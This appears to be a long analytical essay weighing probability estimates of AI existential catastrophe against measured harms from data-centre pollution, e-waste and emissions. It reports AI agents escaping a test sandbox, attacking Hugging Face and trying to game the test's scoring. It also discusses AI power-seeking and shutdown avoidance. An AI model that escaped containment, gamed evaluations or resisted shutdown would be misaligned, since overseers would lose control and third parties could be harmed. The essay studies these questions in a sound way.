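Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Irving gave his in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of leading AI companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that an absurdly high number. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the makers of the series admit that they approached people through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. AI Impacts probably underrepresents staff of the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to in the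 venues where it finds its respondents.

A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of a catastrophe from AI by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said too little was known to give an estimate.

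In another survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers could give their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. Some polls don't collect probabilities. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% chose "very plausible", according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but nobody can convert that into a percentage risk.

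In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The same range for the human researchers in 2023 was 0% to 70%. The agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models probably learned the number from published estimates. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters. Citing both the researchers' 10% and the models' 10% therefore probably counts some of the same opinions twice.

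### Forecasting tournaments

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and may have no particular skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to add that skill in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events like elections and wars. Participants gave their own estimates, then argued in teams for several months and revised them.

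| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. This excludes a future in which billions survive but have permanently lost control to machines, so the experts' 3% can't be compared directly with the 10% from AI Impacts.

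Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants had read each other's arguments, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. Much of it came from broader expectations, such as how quickly technology usually changes the world.

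In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against what had happened. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, the superforecasters had put the chance of this by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

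This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, and if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, their 0.38% is probably too low. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, because people who did well on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction than people who did badly.

### Multiplying the steps

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, so that readers could see where they disagreed with him. A single probability of extinction, by contrast, can be given without any explanation. In Carlsmith's route, AI systems that can plan and act in the world are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their designers did not intend, and they take power from people.

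He estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. This matters because, for three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
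| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith initially put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

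The result is very sensitive to the inputs. It would be 12% if the first five chances were each ten percentage points higher, and 1.8% if they were each ten points lower. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of strong incentives is 70%, 80% or 90%.

Some critics object to the chain itself. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a sceptic who thinks that AI becomes an existential risk only if every one of a series of conditions holds. They reply that AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. That is true of some AI systems, but it doesn't tell us how likely extinction is. A better reply is that a long chain doesn't make an outcome negligible unless some of its steps are unlikely. Six steps with a chance of 80% each give a total of 26%.

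Other critics think Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small. People are reluctant to give a step a 99% chance, even when the earlier steps would make it almost certain, and each estimate that is too low reduces the final probability. The six steps also cover only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power. They leave out deliberate misuse, such as someone using AI to design a lethal virus.

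### Fault trees

A fault tree can include several routes. Engineers draw one by starting with the accident they want to prevent and working backwards to the failures that could cause it. Where all of a set of failures must occur, they multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith does. Where any one is enough, and the failures are independent,

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous AI system could get out of its developers' control in three ways: it escapes (10%), somebody steals it (5%), or somebody releases it on purpose (2%). The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 16%. If people then fail to contain the system in 20% of cases, the chance that it gets out and nobody can contain it is about 3.2%.

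Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong total if the failures share a cause. A company with careless security is more likely to let a system escape and less likely to notice in time. If that raised the chance of failed containment to 60%, the total would triple to 9.7%, even if the chance of escape stayed the same.

In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree of the paths to catastrophe from superintelligent AI, together with measures that might block each path. They offered it as a basis for later calculations, not as an estimate. For a fault tree of an aircraft, engineers can test a valve thousands of times to measure how often it sticks. Nobody has comparable failure rates for superintelligent AI, so most of the numbers would have to come from the same experts who answer surveys. The tree is still useful for finding measures that would block several paths.

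### Whether an AI would seek power

Carlsmith's estimates for misalignment and power-seeking both draw on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. In the June 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual defences of the thesis don't support a claim strong enough for the argument for catastrophe.

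Money would help him achieve many of his goals, one writer says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A prediction of catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI would want power enough to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it, not just that it would find power useful.

One defence is that training will give AI systems the wrong goals. This has happened on a small scale. Researchers rewarded a simulated agent when it could see no dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue, but notes that these were very simple systems and that language models understand far more about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell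 imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds.

The other main defence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. Shutting down leads to the best outcome in only a tenth of all possible rankings of the ten outcomes, so staying on is the better choice for most possible goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such machines would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

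Thorstad objects that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce. There are far more ways to hurt an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to hurt her. He also adds to the model a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. With 90 such states in the example above, the same counting method would predict that nine in ten machines end up in Dreamland.

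Defenders of the thesis had already answered part of this. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a machine whose goals fit the rewards it received in training would still probably avoid being shut down in a new situation. Their result addresses the complaint that the theorem ignores training, but it doesn't show that a machine would try to rule the world. Defenders also distinguish knowing what people want from caring about it. GPT-4o's refusal shows that it could identify the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with a task to finish and the means to finish it. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

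If the paper persuaded a reader to halve both of Carlsmith's original probabilities, of misalignment and of power-seeking, the total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. Her estimate of the risk from people deliberately misusing AI would not change.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR reported, also in August, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to SMARTmania, the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored and how to game it.

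There is now a recorded case of an AI system breaking into a real organisation without permission, so this risk is no longer speculative. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Researchers would also need to know how many similar tests ended without a break-in.

The incident supports part of the argument about power-seeking, since the agents took access nobody had given them because it helped with their task. It also supports the defenders' point that knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because language models can usually explain why it is wrong to break into a company. However, the test was about hacking, so attacking computers was closer to the agents' task than it would have been for an agent booking flights.

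The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were acting to do well in a test, and the published findings don't suggest that they were seeking lasting control over anyone. The damage was also tiny compared with the more than $1 trillion that Carlsmith's step on power-seeking requires. A break-in at one company is not evidence that AI systems could do either of the things an existential catastrophe would require, which are to hold out against people trying to stop them, and to kill everyone or keep humanity permanently powerless.

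AI Impacts' respondents, the tournament's forecasters and Carlsmith gave the estimates above before the break-in. Some of them might now give higher estimates, but there is no formula for working out how much higher.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car crashes, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. They have neither for extinction from AI, so they can rely only on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict what people do on the basis of such judgements.

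They argue that a good record on other questions is weak evidence of skill at judging rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely, unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.01%. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster looks better. But even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none will happen. Human extinction can happen only once, and even a hundred cases would not be enough to settle which forecaster to trust.

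AI Impacts replies that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing at the benefits and harms, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in charge. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough, and would rather people respond with more careful analysis than act on the exact numbers. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy similarly argue that it can be possible to prepare for something that is hard to predict. They are responding to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thinks the future is too uncertain for concerns about AI risk to be worth considering.

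A decision usually implies only an upper or lower limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no minister mentions a number. The government doesn't have to decide between 2% and 17%, because the rule is worth its cost at either figure. A commenter on Hanania's post thought these two figures would call for very similar policies.

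Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when the estimates fall on both sides of the limit. Here the sceptics' 0.12% would justify rejecting the rule, but the worried group's 20% is many times higher than the limit, and the two groups still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion. The assumption that the rule would halve the risk is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the existential risk were negligible. The independent audits that Brauner and Chan propose might qualify, since they are also meant to address present harms. A long halt to training more capable AI would be harder to justify on these grounds, since its cost would be large and much of its benefit would depend on the disputed probability.

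## How AI adds to pollution, waste and climate risk

AI runs on servers that draw power, much of it from coal and gas, and eventually become e-waste. It therefore adds to the harms that people rank against its speculative risks. Its share is still small but growing quickly. Halting the training of more capable AI would reduce the electricity data centres need, a benefit that doesn't depend on how likely AI is to cause extinction.

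The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was 1.5% of world demand, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*. The agency projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. These figures include data centres that do little or no AI work. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew faster, by 50% in 2025 compared with 17% for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

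### Deaths from powering data centres

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimate how many people die because of air pollution from US data centres. The paper first appeared as *The Unpaid Toll*, and the researchers have since revised it. They divide the US grid into 14 regions and calculate, for each one,

data centres' share = electricity used by data centres / all electricity used

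If data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, the researchers then attribute to them 5% of the emissions from its power stations. COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimates where the wind carries the pollutants and how much they raise levels of fine particles and ozone. It then uses exposure-response functions to estimate the resulting deaths and illness, and puts a monetary value on both. The researchers also include diesel backup generators, which they assume emit 10% of what their permits allow. In Virginia the actual figure in 2023 was about 7%.

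| | Electricity (TWh) | Deaths | Health cost | Share of US health costs from burning fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320 to 546) | $6.7 billion | 1.3% |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 (529 to 880) | $11.7 billion | 2.0% |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 (947 to 1,576) | $20.9 billion | 3.5% |

The last column compares data centres with power stations, industry and buildings, but not vehicles. The WHO attributed about 94,000 US deaths to outdoor air pollution in 2019. The 433 deaths are roughly 0.5% of that total, although the two estimates come from different models and years.

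There appears to be no similar estimate for the whole world. If data centres everywhere caused as many deaths per TWh as those in the US, the 485 TWh they used in 2025 would have caused about 1,200 deaths. Some countries have dirtier power stations or more people living downwind, but even ten times the US rate would give only about 12,000 deaths, or 0.15% of the 7.9 million that air pollution causes each year.

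Han and colleagues call the national impact "modest" and are more concerned about who bears it. Households in the worst-affected counties bear about seven times the average cost. Several of these counties are in West Virginia, where coal-fired power stations supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

Using each region's average emissions could make the estimated toll too low. Han and colleagues say that demand from data centres is already delaying the closure of some coal-fired power stations, but the method doesn't attribute all the pollution from those stations to data centres. COBRA's emissions data reflect the rules in force in May 2018, which could make the result too high or too low. The estimate leaves out pollution from making chips and doesn't separate AI from other computing.

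### Gas turbines in Mississippi

Those death estimates come entirely from models, but satellites have measured pollution at one large AI site. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre gets power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. Mississippi's regulators let the turbines operate as temporary, mobile equipment, which exempts them from the emission limits in a power station's permit.

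Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite readings to track nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, within 5 kilometres of the turbines. From April to July 2026, the amount in the air was about 50% higher than at the same hours on the same dates in the two previous years, after allowing for changes in the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020.

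The increase in nitrogen dioxide grew as more turbines arrived, and the extra gas was downwind of them. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

This is strong evidence that the turbines polluted the air, but the satellites couldn't measure the effect on health. Qiang and colleagues used models to estimate that the pollution causes about 4.4 deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. Most of the estimated deaths are far from the site because harmful particles form over several hours as the wind carries the gases away. A newer exposure-response function raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths. Neither figure includes the effects of ozone, of particles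 that come straight from the turbines, or of breathing nitrogen dioxide itself, which can contribute to childhood asthma.

Some of the turbines already have selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Fitting it to the rest would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. On a new turbine, the health benefits exceed the cost over 30 years, but not over the one or two years that a temporary turbine may stay at a site.

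The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of power to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. At Southaven's rate of 3.4 deaths a year per gigawatt of turbines without the control, 27 gigawatts would cause about 90 deaths a year. So pollution from AI can be severe in one neighbourhood but a small part of the national toll.

### Discarded servers

Peng Wang and colleagues published the best-known projection of e-waste from AI in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. They estimated how much computing large language models would need, how many servers would supply it, and how soon owners would discard them. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024), the team projected that the waste would grow from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 400,000 and 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030. The upper figure is about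 3% of the 82 million tonnes of e-waste expected worldwide that year.

*Garbage Out*, a newsletter article, describes the four scenarios. In the slowest, server production grows at its current rate of 41% a year. In the others, demand for computing grows by 85%, 115% or 136% a year. Total waste between 2023 and 2030 ranges from 1.2 million tonnes in the slowest scenario to 5 million in the fastest. The higher figure is about 1% of all e-waste over those years.

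*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites another estimate, that the expansion of data centres could add 4.2 million tonnes of e-waste between 2023 and 2030. It compares this multi-year total with the 62 million tonnes the world produces each year, which suggests a share of about 7%. As a share of the world's e-waste over the same period, it would be under 1%.

Wang and colleagues described their results as "initial gross estimates", according to Government Technology's *How much e-waste is GenAI expected to create by 2030?* They used one Nvidia server, the DGX H100, as the benchmark for future machines. But Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the study of deaths from data centres, called the projection a reasonable gauge in Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*.

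Alex de Vries-Gao, a data scientist in Amsterdam, gives a much lower estimate of 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes of waste a year from AI servers by 2030, according to VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026). That is 0.2 to 0.3% of the expected world total.

The trade publication Resource Recycling (2026) explains the difference. De Vries-Gao started from how many advanced chips the manufacturer TSMC could package, whereas Wang and colleagues started from demand that factories might be unable to meet. He expects servers to last four to six years, while they assumed three. He also objects that earlier estimates treated every server running AI as dedicated to it, when many also do other work. The article's headline says his study cut the projection by 90%, which is true of the upper figures, but the lower one fell by only about two-thirds.

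De Vries-Gao's estimate is probably the better guide to 2030, because the number of servers factories can make limits how many can be thrown away. It is still uncertain, since companies don't publish how many AI servers they own or how often they replace them.

Using servers for longer postpones waste as well as reducing it. Wang and colleagues found that one more year of use could cut e-waste by 62%. But if purchases were growing by 136% a year and every server were retired a year later, the delay alone would cut each year's waste by 58%. Most of the waste avoided by 2030 could therefore arrive in 2031.

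A tonne of servers may also do less harm than a tonne of household electronics in an informal scrapyard. Big technology companies can afford to erase their data and dispose of equipment properly, as Global E-waste Monitor co-author Kees Baldé points out in Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis*, but they may not do so.

### Emissions and possible savings

The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) cites a projection that AI servers in the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes a year by 2030.

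Ten years of emissions at 350 million tonnes a year would warm the world by less than 0.002°C, at the IPCC's rate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. But a single year of those emissions would cause about 79,000 deaths by 2100, at Bressler's rate of one death per 4,434 tonnes. This figure is very rough, because Bressler's rate assumes severe warming. He also calculated it for emissions in 2020, which have more time to cause deaths by 2100 than emissions in 2035 would. Even so, the warming could eventually kill far more people than the air pollution from the same data centres.

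The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI, such as making factories more efficient, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035. That is 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, and nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. The resulting cut in emissions could be much larger than the emissions from data centres.

However, the potential saving of 13 exajoules depends on companies adopting these tools widely. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle. Eco-Business reports that "AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions". Some savings could also lead to more consumption, for example if driverless cars draw people away from public transport. The IEA separately estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel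 the whole saving. It is therefore unclear whether AI will increase or reduce emissions overall.

AI might also help sort e-waste, but the evidence is still early. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can recognise data-centre hardware in photographs. The best model trained for the task classified 65% of the test images correctly, while two people labelling the same image agreed 74% of the time. A trained model recognised only 2.3% of the 57 images of GPU server nodes, which are widely used for AI. None of the photographs came from the floor of a recycling plant, where parts may be dirty, broken or piled up.

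### When one risk changes another

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, even if it never escapes human control. They use Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

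They describe three ways AI could worsen climate change. Computing uses energy, companies can use AI to find and extract oil and gas, and social media algorithms can spread misinformation, which makes it harder to agree on climate policy.

The best evidence that AI adds to climate risk concerns its energy use, although the IEA's figures are more useful than those in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper. The paper cites an estimate of 3 to 3.6% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, but that covers the whole technology industry, not just AI. It also cites 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training one language model, which is about a millionth of the 350 million tonnes projected for data centres in 2035. AI's energy use adds to warming, but nobody has shown that it makes a climate catastrophe much more likely.

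The other two links are more conjectural. Companies use AI in oil and gas exploration, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much extra fuel people burn as a result. They cite evidence that social media algorithms amplify content that makes people angry and that organised disinformation campaigns have exploited this, but they don't show that either has changed climate policy or raised emissions. Climate misinformation has a long history, so testing this link would mean measuring how much AI has added to it, whether that changed people's votes or behaviour, and whether emissions rose as a result.

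The paper's links between AI and other dangers are conjectural too. It suggests, for example, that an AI arms race could make nuclear war more likely and that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. It presents all this as a hypothesis and mostly leaves out AI's benefits, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers these risks on balance.

If any of the links is strong, a ranking of separate risks can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe directly and climate change has a 1.6% chance, but that the climate risk would be only 0.8% without AI. A ranking would put climate change first, but removing AI would lower the total risk by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for removing climate change. These reductions add up to 3.4 points, more than the total risk of 2.6%, because both include the 0.8 points that AI adds to the climate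 risk. If AI reduced the climate risk instead, removing it would lower the total by less than one point.

Nobody knows the real equivalent of that 0.8%. If energy use were the only link, the figure would probably be too small to change a ranking, so the order depends on whether misinformation or another conjectural link matters. Measured harms overlap too, since the deaths attributed to the turbines in Southaven count towards the tolls of both air pollution and AI.

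## Putting measured deaths and uncertain catastrophes on one scale

Air pollution causes an estimated 7.9 million deaths a year, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. One way to compare them is by expected deaths, which for the catastrophe means its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The break-even probability is the one at which this figure equals the death toll from pollution. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe is more likely than that should rank it above pollution, at least by expected deaths.

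### The break-even probability

For a harm that kills D people a year over T years, and a catastrophe that would kill N people,

break-even probability = (D × T) / N

At 7.9 million deaths a year, air pollution would kill about 590 million people in the 75 years from 2026 to 2100. Human extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive, so the expected deaths from each would be equal if the probability of extinction were about 7% (590 million divided by 8.2 billion).

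Counting healthy years instead of deaths lowers the break-even probability to about 5%. Air pollution takes away 232 million healthy years annually, or 17.4 billion over 75 years. Extinction would take away 328 billion if each living person has 40 healthy years left on average. The probability is lower because the typical victim of pollution is older than the typical person and has fewer healthy years left.

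Both results depend on some large assumptions:

- The yearly toll of pollution stays the same until 2100.
- The catastrophe kills everyone, and the population at the time is the same as today's.
- A 7% chance of losing everyone is exactly as bad as losing 7% of people for certain.
- People who would have been born after an extinction count for nothing.

The calculation in healthy years also mixes two conventions, because the 232 million uses the GBD's generous standard life expectancy and the 40 years remaining for the average living person do not. If the GBD standard gave that person 55 more years, the break-even probability would be 3.9%.

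The comparison also depends on whose years count. If only people alive today count, a catastrophe in 2090 would take few years of life from them, because most would already be dead. The 5% figure would then be right only if the catastrophe came soon.

Several of the other assumptions are easy to vary:

| Change to the central case | Deaths from pollution (millions) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
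| None | 593 | 7.2% |
| Low end of the uncertainty interval, 6.4 million a year | 480 | 5.9% |
| High end, 9.4 million a year | 705 | 8.6% |
| Toll falls by 2% a year | 308 | 3.8% |
| Toll rises by 1% a year | 876 | 10.7% |
| 10 billion people alive at the catastrophe | 593 | 5.9% |
| 10 years instead of 75 | 79 | 1.0% |
| 100 years instead of 75 | 790 | 9.6% |

It is hard to say whether deaths from air pollution will rise or fall. The age-adjusted death rate has been falling, but the Health Effects Institute expects the number of deaths to rise in the coming years because populations are ageing and much of the world still has very dirty air.

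The length of the period matters more than the trend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which are concentrated around one event, and treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk. Pollution deaths build up every year, like a state risk. If the danger from AI falls mostly within the next decade, a longer period adds hundreds of millions of pollution deaths but very little risk from AI. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes extinction by 2036, and almost none afterwards, would rank AI far above pollution over ten years but below it over 75.

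### Where the estimates for AI fall

The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. That comes to 246 million expected deaths, less than half the toll from pollution. The median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey would come to 820 million, well above pollution's toll, so two respectable estimates rank AI and pollution in opposite order.

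However, the 10% also includes permanent loss of control without extinction, and the question had no time limit. If half of the 10% were for outcomes without extinction, the remaining 5% would be below the break-even point.

The tournament's 3% leaves out catastrophes that fall short of extinction. The same experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Subtracting one median from the other suggests, roughly, a 9% chance of a disaster on that scale with survivors. If each such disaster killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the expected death toll would rise from 246 million to 320 million. If they killed half of humanity on average, it would be 615 million, slightly more than the toll from pollution. The ranking therefore depends on the average severity of these disasters, which the tournament's two questions don't cover.

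The superforecasters' 0.38% gives a clearer answer. It comes to 31 million expected deaths, or about four years of air pollution.

### What happens in money

Economists usually put risks of death on one scale with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. Researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they accept for dangerous work.

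Converting deaths into money affects the comparison only if some lives are valued more than others, as when richer people's lives get higher values because they can pay more for safety. A single value would cancel out. About 90% of deaths from air pollution are in low- and middle-income countries, but extinction would kill everyone. If a life were worth $10 million in rich countries, where 15% of people live, and $1 million elsewhere (both values are invented), the average pollution death would count for $1.9 million and the average extinction death for $2.35 million. The break-even probability would fall from 7.2% to 5.8% even though no one's danger had changed, which many people would see as a reason to use one value for everybody.

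The comparison changes more if a government counts only its own citizens. At the WHO's figure of about 94,000 deaths a year, outdoor air pollution would kill about 7 million Americans over 75 years, or 2.1% of a population of 330 million. That makes the American break-even point 2.1%. The tournament experts' 3% is above it, though well below the break-even point for the world, so an American official and a global health agency could accept the same estimates and still rank the two dangers differently.

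### Discounting

Discounting, which lowers the social cost of carbon, can also change this comparison. At a rate of 2% a year, the 593 million pollution deaths count as about 306 million deaths today. The weight of the catastrophe depends on when it happens:

| When extinction would occur | Break-even probability at 2% a year |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 4.5% |
| In 25 years | 6.1% |
| In 60 years | 12.2% |
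| Equally likely in any of the 75 years | 7.2% |

Discounting doesn't change the last row, because there both harms are spread over the period in the same way. Discounting gives more relative weight to whichever danger comes sooner, so it strengthens Hinton's case, which rests on urgency, and weakens the case of anyone who expects dangerous AI only late in the century.

Discounting the future is easier to justify for money than for lives. Money invested today grows, so $100 now can pay for more than $100 of protection later. Agencies also discount because people prefer benefits sooner, but it is much less obvious that a death in 2080 matters less than a death this year just because it happens later.

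### Cost-benefit cases for spending on catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use these ordinary methods to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the dangers are independent,

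1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

That is about 1.85% a decade. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade would be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then cost a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

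1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that becomes $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the paper uses a low value for each life and a high discount rate, and gives no weight to foreigners. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which it treats as more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

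The weak point is the cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe, which is a judgement. The argument for it is that, across a large number of imagined worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. On the cautious figures, the package would still pay for itself with a cut of 0.062 points, but nobody has shown that it would achieve even that.

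The result also has less to do with AI than it first appears to. More than 90% of the costs Shulman and Thornley itemise are for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI. The pandemic spending can be justified separately, without estimating the risk of an unprecedented event. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. There is no comparable record for AI. On the same cautious valuation, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but whether the money would achieve it is again a matter of judgement.

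In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks a similar question about AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by limiting their activity to avoid that risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person.

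In his model, people divide their income between consumption and making extinction less likely. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

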